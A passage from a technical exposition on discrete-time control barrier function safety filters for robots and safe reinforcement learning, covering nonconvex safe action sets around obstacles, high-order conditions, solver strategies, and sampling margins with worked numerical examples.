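Put a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m at the origin and the agent at (−1, 0). The agent again chooses its velocity, now without a speed limit, and holds it for T = 0.5 s. With h = |q|² − 0.25, the current value is 0.75. For γ = 0.5 the next value has to be at least 0.375, so the next position must satisfy |q|² ≥ 0.625. Since the next position is (−1 + 0.5v_x, 0.5v_y), this means

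(v_x − 2)² + v_y² ≥ 2.5

The forbidden velocities form a disc centred at (2, 0) with radius 1.58. Its centre is the velocity that would put the agent in the middle of the obstacle at the next sample. The radius depends on γ:

| γ | Smallest permitted h at the next sample | Radius of the forbidden disc (m/s) | Fastest head-on approach (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
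| 0.1 | 0.675 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

The last column gives the highest speed straight towards the obstacle at which the agent still stops short of the forbidden disc.

The velocities (2, 1.6) and (2, −1.6) are both safe for γ = 0.5. They take the agent to (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), directly above and below the obstacle, where h = 0.39. Their average, (2, 0), takes the agent to the obstacle's centre. A learning agent whose policy averages two good demonstrations, one passing on each side, would propose this velocity.

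The filter cannot choose by distance either, because every point on the rim of the forbidden disc is equally far from the proposal (2, 0). The filter is extremely sensitive near this proposal, turning (2, 0.01) into (2, 1.58) and (2, −0.01) into (2, −1.58), so sensor noise can determine which side the agent passes on. If the noise changes sign from step to step, the corrections can alternate between the two sides. For the proposal (2.1, 0), the nearest safe action is (3.58, 0), which puts the next sample on the far side of the obstacle even though the straight path there runs through the obstacle.

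One can avoid the choice by linearising h at the current state. The gradient of h at (−1, 0) is (−2, 0), and the linearised one-step condition is

0.75 − v_x ≥ 0.375, or v_x ≤ 0.375

This is also the derivative condition with a = γ/T = 1 per second. Because h is convex, it never falls below its tangent, so its true value is at least as large as the linearised one. Any velocity that satisfies the condition is therefore safe at the next sample. If h is concave, its tangent lies above it and the linearised value can be too high, which is why the tangential step out of the disc passed the derivative condition.

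But the half-plane v_x ≤ 0.375 excludes both (2, 1.6) and (2, −1.6), so the agent can't get round the obstacle on either side in one step. If it keeps proposing (2, 0), the filter lets it advance to −0.81 m, then to −0.69 m, and it slowly approaches the obstacle without turning aside. An agent that proposes some sideways motion can still get round in several steps, because the half-plane's orientation changes as the agent moves.

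The cost of linearising depends on the speed and the period. If γ = T·(1 per second), multiplying out the exact condition at (−1, 0) gives

v_x ≤ 0.375 + ½T|u|²

so the linearised version omits exactly the term ½T|u|². At a speed of 2 m/s and T = 0.5 s, the exact condition permits a forward velocity of up to 1.375 m/s, more than three times the linearised limit. At T = 0.1 s it permits 0.575 m/s, and at T = 0.01 s only 0.395 m/s. The forbidden disc grows as T shrinks, and the part of its rim within the agent's reach becomes almost straight. For a slow agent that decides often, the half-plane loses little. An agent that covers a large part of the obstacle's width in one hold loses most of its useful actions.

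### When the next position does not depend on the action

In the obstacle example, the agent commands velocity. If an agent commands acceleration instead, the action may not appear in the one-step condition. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines the relative degree in discrete time as the number of steps before the action appears in h. Liu and colleagues note that this number, unlike the relative degree in continuous time, can depend on how the engineer discretized the differential equation.

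Take a vehicle that drives towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed towards the wall is w, and the action b is its braking deceleration. The Euler method, the simplest way to obtain a discrete model, assumes that the speed at the start of the step applies throughout:

d_(k+1) = d_k − T·w_k
w_(k+1) = w_k − T·b_k

With h = d, the one-step condition is w_k ≤ γd_k/T. The action b_k does not appear in it because the model has relative degree 2. For T = 0.1 s, γ = 0.1 and d = 1 m, every action satisfies the condition at speeds up to 1 m/s, even full acceleration towards the wall. Above 1 m/s, no action satisfies it, so the filter has no solution.

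The exact step for a constant deceleration contains one more term:

d_(k+1) = d_k − T·w_k + ½T²·b_k

Paredes Salazar and colleagues use this version for a simulated vehicle in the plane. The action now appears after one step, so the relative degree is 1, but at their period of 0.01 s the action's coefficient is only 0.00005. Changing the next position by a millimetre therefore takes an acceleration of 20 m/s². Their filter, which places no limit on acceleration, kept the vehicle out of both obstacles. Real motors do limit acceleration, so with them such a condition may have no solution.

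For the vehicle at the wall, solving the exact condition for the braking gives

b_k ≥ 2(T·w_k − γd_k)/T²

At a distance of 1 m and a speed of 2 m/s, with T = 0.1 s and γ = 0.1, the filter has to brake at 20 m/s², although constant braking at 2 m/s² is enough to stop before the wall. Shortening the period to T = 0.01 s, with γ = 0.01 to keep the decay rate roughly the same, raises the required braking to 200 m/s².

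The exact condition also produces a new kind of chattering. It limits the average speed during the hold to γd/T, so a hold that starts fast has to end slow, and the next one may end fast again. Suppose the agent keeps proposing to accelerate towards the wall and the motors are strong enough. Starting from 2 m/s, the vehicle brakes to a standstill in the first hold, accelerates to 1.8 m/s in the second and brakes to slightly below zero in the third. The vehicle meets the one-step condition at every sample, but its acceleration swings between about −20 and +18 m/s². The action's small coefficient in the exact step causes the same kind of problem as a small L_g h in continuous time.

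A better choice of h removes the difficulty. Autenrieb and colleagues simulate a quadrotor with the Euler model and two spherical obstacles. Their safety function adds a velocity term to the clearance:

h = clearance + τ·(speed directly away from the obstacle), with τ = 0.6 s

In the Euler model, the next position does not depend on the action the filter chooses, and the next velocity is affine in the commanded acceleration. The one-step condition is therefore one linear inequality per obstacle, even though the obstacles are round and h is not concave. With linear limits on the acceleration, the filter is a quadratic program.

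This convenience depends on the Euler approximation, which leaves out the extra distance a real quadrotor moves while holding an acceleration, ½T² times that acceleration. With their period of 0.15 s and an acceleration of 3.2 m/s², their horizontal limit along each axis, the omitted distance is 3.6 cm per step. This is not negligible, because the conventional filter came within 6.2 cm of an obstacle at the sampling times in the run they plot. They state that their safety argument applies to the discretised model.

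### High-order conditions

There is also a general recipe for an action that appears only after several steps, and Xiong, Zhai and colleagues, in *Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, treat this high-order case. For relative degree 2, in the notation of Liu and colleagues and with constant fractions γ₁ and γ₂, start from ψ₀ = h and define

ψ₁(x_k) = h(x_(k+1)) − (1 − γ₁)·h(x_k)

This is the amount by which the step clears the one-step condition. Since the action does not yet appear in h(x_(k+1)), ψ₁ depends only on the current state. The filter then applies the one-step condition to ψ₁ instead of h:

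ψ₁(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ₂)·ψ₁(x_k)

The proof uses the earlier induction twice. If ψ₁ starts non-negative, the filter keeps it non-negative at every sample. Each step then meets the one-step condition for h, so h also stays non-negative if it started non-negative. For relative degree m, the same construction produces m functions, and the action appears in the last of the resulting conditions.

Both starting requirements matter. For the vehicle at the wall, ψ₁ = γ₁d − Tw in the Euler model, so the guarantee excludes any start at which w exceeds γ₁d/T. To cover a vehicle that is 1 m away and travels at 2 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, γ₁ must be at least 0.2. Working out the condition on ψ₁ gives the required braking:

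b_k ≥ ((γ₁ + γ₂)·T·w_k − γ₁γ₂·d_k)/T²

With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² in the first step and 3.2 m/s² in the second, and the braking keeps falling by a fifth per step. With γ = 0.2, the one-step condition on the exact model would require no braking in the first step and, if the vehicle coasts, 8 m/s² in the second. The high-order condition requires braking earlier because it limits the approach speed as well as the distance.

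Each additional order adds another fraction to tune, and Liu and colleagues warn that these parameters can make the controller overly cautious or leave it without a feasible action. The high-order condition does not make the safe action set convex either. For a round obstacle and an agent that commands acceleration, the Euler model predicts the position two steps ahead as q_k + 2T·v_k + T²·u_k, where v_k is the current velocity. The forbidden accelerations again fill a disc, so the filter still has to choose which side of the disc to take.

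## Finding a safe action when the safe set is not convex

When the safe actions do not form a convex set, a filter can solve a convex problem that leaves some of them out, or it can search the full set, which may fail to find a safe action even when one exists. Convex problems take less computation and are more predictable, so a designer would normally try them first.

### Affine safety functions

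*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) kept the filter a quadratic program by allowing only affine safety functions, h = pᵀx + q, where p is a fixed vector and q is a number. Each step then requires solving one small quadratic program, provided that the next state is affine in the action.

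Part of their model is unknown, and a Gaussian process learns it from data. This is a statistical model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The filter requires

(predicted h) − k·|p|ᵀσ ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k) − ε

where σ contains the standard deviations, |p| the absolute values of p, and k sets how cautious the filter is. The slack ε ≥ 0 lets the program break the condition when the actuator limits leave no safe action. A very large penalty, such as 10¹², keeps ε at zero whenever possible.

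The slack also limits how far the system can stray. If the prediction error stays within the margin, h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k) − ε, and adding ε/γ to both sides gives

h(x_(k+1)) + ε/γ ≥ (1 − γ)·(h(x_k) + ε/γ)

This is the one-step condition for the function h + ε/γ. If the program's slack is at most ε everywhere in the enlarged set, h stays at or above −ε/γ at the sampling times. With γ = 0.1, a slack of 0.01 allows h to fall to −0.1.

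Cheng and colleagues state that this guarantee holds with the same probability as the Gaussian process bound, for example 95 percent for k = 2. But that probability applies to a single prediction, and a run of a thousand steps requires a thousand predictions. A guarantee for the whole run needs error bounds that hold at every visited state at once. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on an inverted pendulum and a car following other cars, the agents stayed safe throughout training and learned faster than the standard algorithms alone.

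Several affine functions together, like the constraints on the quadrotor, can describe only a convex region. They can keep a robot inside a room, but they cannot describe the free space around a pillar. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) allows curved boundaries by constructing concave safety functions for a linear model. Because the functions are concave, the filter remains a convex program, but the safe set still has to be convex.

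### Linearising the condition

To handle an obstacle, the filter can replace h by a tangent. Let x̄ be a reference for the next state, such as the state that the agent's proposal would produce, and let z = x_(k+1) − x̄. Taylor's theorem gives

h(x_(k+1)) = h(x̄) + ∇h(x̄)·z + ½zᵀ∇²h(ξ)z

for some state ξ between x̄ and x_(k+1). The filter keeps the first two terms, which are linear in the action if the next state is affine in it. If h is convex, the last term is never negative, so the linearised condition is as safe at any x̄ as it was at the current state. If h can curve downwards, the filter has to subtract a bound on the last term. The same goes for a model that is nonlinear in the action, such as a robot driving along an arc, because the combined function h(F(x, u)) can curve downwards even when h does not.

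The filter's result depends on the choice of x̄. In the earlier obstacle example, the agent was at (−1, 0), with T = 0.5 s, γ = 0.5 and an obstacle of radius 0.5 m at the origin. Linearising at the current position ruled out passing the obstacle on either side. Suppose the agent proposes the velocity (2, 1) m/s, which would take it to (0, 0.5), on the obstacle's edge. Linearising there requires a sideways velocity of at least 1.75 m/s, so the filter returns (2, 1.75). If the filter linearises again at the position this action leads to, the requirement falls to 1.59 m/s, close to the exact value of 1.58. Each round requires solving one quadratic program. Because h is convex, every intermediate answer is safe, so the filter can stop when time runs out.

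The method fails for the proposal (2, 0), which leads to the obstacle's centre. The gradient is zero there, so the linearised condition has no solution even though many safe actions exist. Shifting the reference point slightly sideways fixes this, and the direction of the shift determines which side of the obstacle the agent passes on.

Usevitch and colleagues use a separating line or plane instead of a tangent to h. At each step, a convex program finds the point P of the obstacle closest to the current state. The plane passes through P at right angles to the line from P to the state. A second convex program then finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the next state on the current state's side of the plane. The designer can move the plane away from the obstacle by a small buffer. The agent must start outside every obstacle, and a finite number of convex shapes must cover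 the unsafe set.

For the agent at (−1, 0) without a buffer, P is (−0.5, 0) and the forward velocity can be at most 1 m/s. The exact condition with γ = 1 gives the same limit for head-on motion, whereas a tangent to h at the current position would allow only 0.75 m/s. The current position is also on the safe side of the plane, so a straight move stays clear of the obstacle between samples. However, the method still rules out (2, 1.6) and (2, −1.6), the direct routes past the obstacle. In simulations of a bicopter, an aircraft with two rotors, the method appeared considerably faster and more reliable than nonconvex optimisation.

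Paredes Salazar and colleagues use the current state to select which part of the condition to enforce. For an obstacle with straight sides, this means choosing a side that the agent is already beyond and requiring the next position to be beyond it too. Their general version selects eigenvalues of a matrix-valued safety function and guarantees that each one shrinks by at most a fixed fraction per step.

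### Nonlinear optimisation from several starting points

The agent now has limits like those of an aircraft, which cannot stop and may turn more sharply to one side. Its forward velocity must lie between 1 and 3 m/s and its sideways velocity between −1 and 1.5 m/s. The half-plane from the current position permits at most 0.375 m/s forwards, which is below the 1 m/s minimum, so the linearised filter has no solution. The exact condition leaves two small regions of safe actions, around (1, 1.5) and (3, 1.5).

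A nonlinear solver works with the exact condition, but it usually improves its answer only in small steps. If it starts from a negative sideways velocity, it may stop at (1, −1), which is unsafe, because every small change within the limits makes the violation worse. It then reports that the problem is infeasible. If it starts from (1.2, 1), it can reach the pocket around (1, 1.5).

The remedy is to run the solver from several starting points, such as the agent's proposal, the previous action, a known evasive action and the corners of the permitted range. Computation time grows with the number of starts unless they run in parallel. Usevitch and colleagues warn that nonconvex solvers take longer and give few guarantees of finding the best solution, and Squires and colleagues say that such problems cannot in general be solved in real time. A filter therefore needs a time limit and a safe action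 to use if the solver does not find one in time.

A local solution that meets the exact condition is as safe as the global one, although it may change the agent's action more than necessary. Since solvers tolerate small constraint violations, the filter should recheck the condition at the action the solver returns.

### Scoring a batch of candidates

A filter can also test many actions instead of using derivatives. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a neural network to estimate the smallest safety margin a system will reach under the worst disturbances. This estimate serves as h. At each step, the filter predicts the next state for a batch of candidate actions, evaluates the network at each predicted state and takes the safe candidate closest to the agent's proposed action. If no candidate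 is safe, a learned recovery policy chooses the action.

Their condition requires the next barrier value to be at least (1 − γ) times the current one and never below zero. Outside the safe set, this is stricter than the one-step condition because the system must return to the set in a single step.

They tested the filter in a racing simulation with a deliberately poor controller. Without the filter, the car crashed in 56 percent of runs on the training tracks and 48 percent on new tracks. With it, the car did not crash in 50 runs of 40 seconds each, at average speeds above 9 m/s. Fifty runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6 percent per run. A physical model car with the filter completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s, despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Without the filter, it collided three times in its first lap.

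If the learned function is exact and the disturbances stay within the training limits, some available action is safe, but a finite batch may not contain it. Feng and colleagues' argument that a safe candidate always exists under these conditions therefore holds for the full set of available actions, but not for every batch. For the aircraft-like agent, the two safe pockets make up 2.4 percent of the permitted actions. A batch of 100 actions drawn uniformly at random has about a 9 percent chance of missing both pockets, and a batch of 200 has less than a 1 percent chance.

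A filter that scores candidate actions can easily check the path as well as the final position. The action (3, 1.5) leads to a safe position but passes about 5 cm into the obstacle on the way, as do nearly all the actions in the faster pocket. The filter can reject these actions if it also evaluates h partway through the hold, but the chance that 100 random candidates all fail then rises to about 30 percent.

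Including the four corners of the permitted range among the candidates would find (1, 1.5) immediately. But with 29 action components there are 537 million corners, and random candidates cover such a space very sparsely. Each step requires one model prediction and one evaluation of h per candidate, and the candidates can be processed in parallel.

### Learning the override

A neural network can learn to supply the replacement action. Squires and colleagues gave a network the state and the agent's proposal u_p, and trained it to minimise

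½|u_p − u|² − κ·c(x, u)

where c is the amount by which the network's action u clears the one-step condition. The weight κ rises when the network violates the condition. Nothing in this training guarantees a safe output, so they added a line search, which tests points on the segment between the proposal and a known safe action and takes the closest one that passes. A second search between the proposal and the network's output can find a smaller correction.

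They compared this with two simpler overrides, one using the line search without the network and the other applying the known safe action directly. For their simulated car, the known safe action is to brake and steer parallel to the road. All three methods kept every recorded state safe during training, in both the driving task and a task with a model aircraft. In the aircraft task, learning methods without a barrier function each had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes.

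The network added almost no reward in the aircraft task. It helped in the driving task, although even the fixed override matched the best method without a barrier. Training was also faster with the fixed override. One round took 19.9 seconds instead of 34.5 for the aircraft, and 25.5 instead of 77.1 for the car, mainly because the filter evaluated the condition less often.

In the aircraft task, the agent with the fixed override triggered its override least often. Squires and colleagues infer that the agent had learned to avoid the large correction. An exact projection is therefore less important for an agent that trains with its filter than for one that gets a filter after training.

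The line search also suits the aircraft-like agent. If the proposed action is (2, 0) and the known safe action is (1, 1.5), the search ends near (1.12, 1.32). It tests only a few points on one segment, however many components the action has.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search entirely with a filter network. A second network, the critic, estimates an action's peak harm, which is the highest value −h would reach if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. The filter network learns to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping this estimate below zero. In operation, the filter takes one pass through the network and needs no system model or optimisation.

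In one test, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without touching a protected region. The method reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned condition is a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Adding an exact check and a line search would provide a formal certificate, but only if h is valid, the model is reliable and a safe action is known.

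### Planning several steps ahead

A one-step filter can push the agent up to an obstacle that a small turn earlier would have avoided. A predictive controller plans a sequence of actions, applies the first and plans again at the next sample. The designer can impose the one-step condition at every planned step.

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) search for safe actions using a model and a safety function, h, that the agent learns during operation. Their optimiser samples action sequences, simulates them and discards those that violate the barrier condition. Because the system is random, they impose the condition on the expected value of h. An acceptable average can include unsafe outcomes. For example, if h is equally likely to be 1 or −0.2, its average is 0.4, although the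 negative value is unsafe.

They therefore bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Suppose h starts at 0.5, γ is 0.01 and Gaussian disturbances change h with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 per step. An older bound, which uses only the range of h, from −1 to 1, puts the probability of leaving within 100 steps at 78 percent at most. Their bound also uses the fact that large deviations are rare, and lowers this to about 9 percent. Both bounds assume that the real system meets the condition in expectation, but the optimiser can check the condition only on the learned model.

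Squires and colleagues note that a nonlinear predictive problem requires too much computation as the horizon grows, so a planner may fail to find a solution in time. Autenrieb and colleagues avoid online planning by training a network to estimate how much future intervention each state will require. Their filter can then correct the agent early, even if the action it currently proposes is safe. Over 100 new starting positions, the filter roughly halved the average total intervention compared with the usual nearest-action filter, and it took less computation than the predictive filter they tested.

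Their method keeps the one-step condition as a hard constraint but lets the filter relax the learned condition. The new filter therefore has a solution exactly when the ordinary filter does. A poor estimate can waste effort, but it cannot make an unsafe action acceptable.

### An empty safe set or a failed search

When a filter finds no safe action, either none exists or the search missed one. If none exists, a better solver will not help, and the designer needs stronger actuators, a different h or an earlier intervention. If the search missed one, the designer needs more candidates, other starting points or a less restrictive approximation.

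| Method | No safe action exists | The search misses a safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Affine h | Slack keeps the violation as small as possible | Does not happen if the model is exact and affine in the action |
| Linearised condition | The program has no solution | The program also has no solution; another reference point may help |
| Nonlinear solver | It stops at an unsafe action | It may stop at the same kind of action; another start may help |
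| Batch of candidates | The fallback policy acts | The fallback policy acts, perhaps with a larger correction than necessary |
| Line search | The known action no longer passes, and the guarantee is lost | Does not happen if the known action passes, but the result may not be the nearest |
| Learned filter | It moves towards the least predicted harm | It may return an unsafe action without warning |
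| Predictive controller | No plan survives, so it needs a fallback | No plan survives, so it needs a fallback |

When the search finds no safe action, a quick test is to evaluate the exact condition at the fallback action. If the fallback passes, the search missed a safe action, and the filter can apply the fallback. If it fails, another safe action may still exist. When the constraints are linear, a solver can prove that no safe action exists. Otherwise, the designer can test a fine grid of actions offline and rule out the actions between grid points with a bound on how quickly h at the next sample changes with the action.

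When the set really is empty, the action nearest to the proposal is no longer defined, and a small correction may do more harm than a large one. With no safe action available, the filter of Zhang and colleagues minimises

|u − u_p|² + λ·Q(x, u)

where Q is the predicted peak harm and λ a large weight. Comparing the minimiser with the least harmful action shows that its predicted harm is higher by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two available actions. For 29 components between −1 and 1, D² is 116, so λ = 1,000 leaves a gap of at most 0.116. This bound applies to the exact minimiser, and the trained network only approximates it. After a strong push, their humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the person it was supposed to protect.

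### How a jumping filter affects learning

When the set of safe actions is convex, the nearest-action filter never moves two proposals farther apart. Around an obstacle it can, as it did with the proposals near (2, 0) for the agent without speed limits. If that agent explores by adding a little random noise to (2, 0), almost identical proposals can make it pass on the left, pass on the right or nearly stop, and they earn very different rewards.

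When a proposed action lies inside the forbidden disc, whose radius is 1.58, at a distance d from the centre, the filter multiplies small changes perpendicular to the line from the centre to the proposal by 1.58/d, which is 158 at d = 0.01. Small changes along that line have no effect. For example, the proposals (2, 0.1) and (2, 1.5) both become (2, 1.58), so the agent cannot tell from the reward that the second was almost safe. An agent that learns from the gradient of the reward can therefore get a very large gradient perpendicular to the line when the proposal is near the centre, but it gets no gradient along the line.

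A filter can avoid the jump by keeping to one side of the obstacle until the agent has passed. The agent's observations must then include that side, because the same position and proposed action can lead to different results depending on it. A learned override causes a similar problem when it changes during training. Squires and colleagues point out that such changes violate the Markov assumption, which requires the outcome to depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues keep the filter fixed during each update of the agent's policy.

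*Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* argues that projecting actions onto a safe set removes the convergence guarantees of the underlying learning method. It replaces the policy and filter with a single sampling stage that satisfies the safety constraints and keeps those guarantees. Zhang and colleagues show that an agent whose actions pass through a perfect safety filter can still achieve the highest reward of any safe policy. Such a filter leaves safe actions unchanged and always keeps the system in states from which it can remain safe. The two results are compatible because training may not find an optimal policy even when one exists.

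## Margins added to the derivative condition

The one-step condition accounts for the hold, but it can turn the filter's quadratic program into a nonconvex problem. A designer can keep the quadratic program by tightening the derivative condition instead:

L_f h(x_k) + L_g h(x_k)u_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν

The filter checks this inequality only at the samples, and the inequality is still linear in the action. If ν is large enough, h stays non-negative between the samples as well as at them. If ν is larger than necessary, the agent loses access to part of the safe set. A margin on the predicted next value of h serves the same purpose, but the constraint is then as nonlinear in the action as the one-step condition.

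### What a margin costs

Breeden and colleagues measure how restrictive the added margin is in two ways. The first, the controller margin, is ν itself. A larger ν requires a stronger action at the same state, and they warn that a very large ν can require actions outside the available range, which makes the CBF useless for that system. The requirement is strictest on the boundary, where h must rise at a rate of at least ν, while the original condition only requires that h not fall.

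The physical margin δ is the largest value of h at which α(h) = ν. Nearer the edge, α(h) is smaller than ν and the filter forces h to rise, so the agent may be unable to use the strip between h = 0 and h = δ. If ν is constant and α(h) = a·h, then δ = ν/a. Raising a therefore shrinks the strip if ν stays the same, but in some of the formulas below ν grows with a.

### Lipschitz bounds

Let s(x, u) be the margin by which action u satisfies the original derivative condition at state x. The tightened filter guarantees s(x_k, u_k) ≥ ν. During the hold, u_k stays fixed but the state moves from x_k to x(t), so s can change. If s cannot drop by more than ν, the derivative condition holds throughout the hold, and h stays non-negative as in continuous time.

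The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its value and the change in the state that causes it. Writing u_max for the size of the largest available action, let

l₁ = (constant of L_f h) + u_max·(constant of L_g h) + (constant of α(h))

Then s drops by at most l₁·|x(t) − x_k|, and it remains to bound how far the state can move in T seconds.

Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems*, derived such a margin for a robotic hand that must not let an object slip or roll off its fingertips. The motors apply torques, so limits on position have relative degree 2, and the tightened condition applies to a function built from h and its rate. Their bound on the distance grows exponentially with T. In the notation of Breeden and colleagues, the resulting margin is

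ν = (l₁Δ/l₂)·(e^(l₂T) − 1)

Here Δ is the maximum speed of the state, |f(x) + g(x)u|, over the safe set and the available actions, and l₂ is l₁ without the contribution of α(h).

The exponential comes from treating x_k as a second solution of the differential equation, and two solutions can drift apart faster and faster. Breeden and colleagues point out that x_k is a constant. A state with top speed Δ moves at most TΔ away from it, so

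ν = l₁TΔ

is enough. This linear margin is always smaller, because e^z − 1 exceeds z for every positive z. The two formulas nearly agree when l₂T is small, but at l₂T = 10 the exponential margin is about 2,200 times as large.

The work on the robotic hand also removed the continuous-time theorem's assumption that the controller is Lipschitz. A controller that solves a quadratic program may not be Lipschitz when many constraints are active at once, which can happen in a hand because the grasp constraints outnumber the inputs. The proof by Shaw Cortez and colleagues requires only a bounded action that stays constant during each hold. Later work extended the method to groups of robots with adversaries among them, and *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) provides similar robustness guarantees for matrix-valued barrier functions.

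### The largest drop among reachable states

A Lipschitz constant takes the steepest change of each term, wherever and in whatever direction it occurs, and the margin then assumes that the system moves that way at top speed. Breeden and colleagues reduce this caution by computing the drop itself:

ν = maximum of s(x_k, u) − s(z, u)

over all available actions u and all states z that the system can reach from x_k within T seconds. For the same set of states, this never exceeds the linear Lipschitz margin.

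For most nonlinear systems the exact reachable set is hard to compute while the controller runs. Any larger set also gives a valid margin, for example a ball of radius TΔ around x_k. The top speed near x_k is at most the speed at x_k plus whatever the system can gain on the way, which leads to

Δ ≤ (|f(x_k)| + |g(x_k)|·u_max) / (1 − (l_f + l_g·u_max)·T)

where l_f and l_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g. The formula is valid only if the denominator is positive.

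### A bound on the second derivative

All of these margins keep the derivative condition true throughout the hold, though safety only requires h to stay non-negative. The last method of Breeden and colleagues constrains h directly.

Let η ≥ 0 bound how strongly h can curve downwards during a hold, so that d²h/dt² ≥ −η at every reachable state and for every available action. Set α(h) = (γ/T)·h, with γ as in the one-step condition, and

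ν = ½Tη

The proof follows h through one hold, where τ is the time since the sample:

1. The second derivative is at least −η, so the rate of h at time τ is at least its rate at the sample minus ητ.
2. Integrating this rate gives h(t_k + τ) ≥ h(x_k) + τ·r − ½ητ², where r is the rate of h at the sample.
3. The filter ensures r ≥ −(γ/T)·h(x_k) + ½Tη. Substituting this bound and collecting terms gives

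h(t_k + τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)·h(x_k) + ½ητ(T − τ)

4. If h(x_k) ≥ 0 and τ lies between 0 and T, neither term on the right is negative. So h stays non-negative up to and including the next sample, where the argument starts again.

At τ = T the last term vanishes, leaving the one-step condition. The filter therefore meets that condition through a linear constraint and also keeps the system safe between samples. The factor ½T cannot be smaller in this proof, because by time τ the margin has added ντ to the bound and the curvature may have removed ½ητ², and these amounts cancel at τ = T only if ν = ½Tη.

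Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half the linear Lipschitz one. The time derivative of h changes no faster than l₂Δ, so ½Tη is at most ½l₂TΔ. The factor of one half comes from the integration, and the contribution of α(h) drops out because the proof no longer has to preserve the derivative condition.

The second-derivative margin also excludes curvature that helps. For a point whose control input is its velocity, η is zero both in front of a flat wall and around a round obstacle, so the filter needs no margin in either case as long as the decay rate is at most 1/T, whereas a Lipschitz margin is positive in both.

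### How the lost strip shrinks with the period

With a = γ/T, the physical margin of the second-derivative method is

δ = ν/a = ηT²/(2γ)

Halving the period T cuts the strip to a quarter of its size. One factor of T comes from the controller margin and the other from the decay rate, which can rise as the period gets shorter.

Raising a does not help a Lipschitz margin in the same way, because the constant of α(h) is a times the constant of h, written l_h here. Dividing the linear margin by a gives

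δ = (l₂/a + l_h)·TΔ

which stays above l_h·TΔ however large a becomes. This limit is the most that h could change in one hold if the system moved at top speed in the worst direction. A filter with a Lipschitz margin thus always keeps at least one full step at top speed in reserve, and halving the period only halves the strip.

### The margins in the disc

For the point in the disc with α(h) = h, L_f h is zero and L_g h = −2qᵀ has Lipschitz constant 2. Inside the disc, h also has Lipschitz constant 2, because its gradient has norm at most 2 there. With u_max = 1, this gives l₁ = 4 and l₂ = 2, and the top speed Δ is 1 m/s. At T = 0.1 s, the exponential margin is 0.443 and the linear margin is 0.4. The largest drop among reachable states is also about 0.4, because the point can move in the worst direction at full speed.

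The second time derivative of h is −2|u|², so η = 2 and the second-derivative margin is 0.1.

| Margin | a (per second) | ν | δ | Width of the lost strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Lipschitz | 1 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 25 cm |
| Linear Lipschitz | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23 cm |
| Second derivative, γ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 cm |
| Second derivative, γ = 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 cm |

In the second-derivative rows, the better bound and the higher decay rate each narrow the strip. At the same decay rate, the better bound reduces its width from 23 cm to 5 cm, and raising a to 1/T reduces it further to half a centimetre. With the linear Lipschitz margin, a = 10 would still leave a strip of 12 cm.

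With γ = 1 and the point on the edge at (1, 0), the tightened condition requires an inward speed of at least 0.05 m/s. If the agent proposes full speed straight up, the filter, which also enforces the speed limit, returns (−0.05, 0.999). The point then moves along a short chord of the disc and returns to the edge exactly when the hold ends. During the second half of the hold h falls, and at the end it is zero and still falling at a rate of 0.1. This breaks the derivative condition, but the point never leaves the disc.

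An agent that rides the tightened constraint at speed v obeys

h_(k+1) = (1 − aT)·h_k + T(ν − Tv²)

and settles at h = (ν − Tv²)/a. Without a margin this was the floor below zero. With ν = 0.1 and full speed the floor is exactly zero, so a fast agent can circle on the edge itself. A slow agent that creeps outwards stops at the physical margin, because the filter reserves room for a speed that the agent isn't using. With the linear Lipschitz margin and a = 1, even an agent circling at full speed stays 16 cm inside.

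Standing still always satisfied the original condition, but with the margin added it fails the condition inside the strip, so the filter pushes a resting agent inwards. This push can take the commanded speed slightly above 1 m/s, which η does not cover. The closed-form filter is then not enough, and the program has to include the speed limit as a constraint.

### Global and local versions

A global margin is a single constant that covers the whole safe set, so the designer can compute it once, offline, and the filter only has to add it. A local margin covers only the states that the system can reach from x_k during the next hold, so the filter has to recompute it at every sample. A local margin gains nothing for the disc, because η is the same everywhere, but it helps if the worst curvature occurs only in part of the safe set, for example at high speed. A global margin may not exist if some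 states are unbounded. In a spacecraft test, Breeden and colleagues had to cap the angular velocity because the global margins were otherwise unbounded.

Local margins take time to compute, and the held action stays in effect during that time. On a 3.5 GHz computer running MATLAB, Breeden and colleagues needed 18 to 28 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond period for a simple wheeled robot and 45 to 71 milliseconds for the spacecraft. The second-derivative margin was the fastest to compute for both systems. Each global margin took less than a minute and had to be computed only once.

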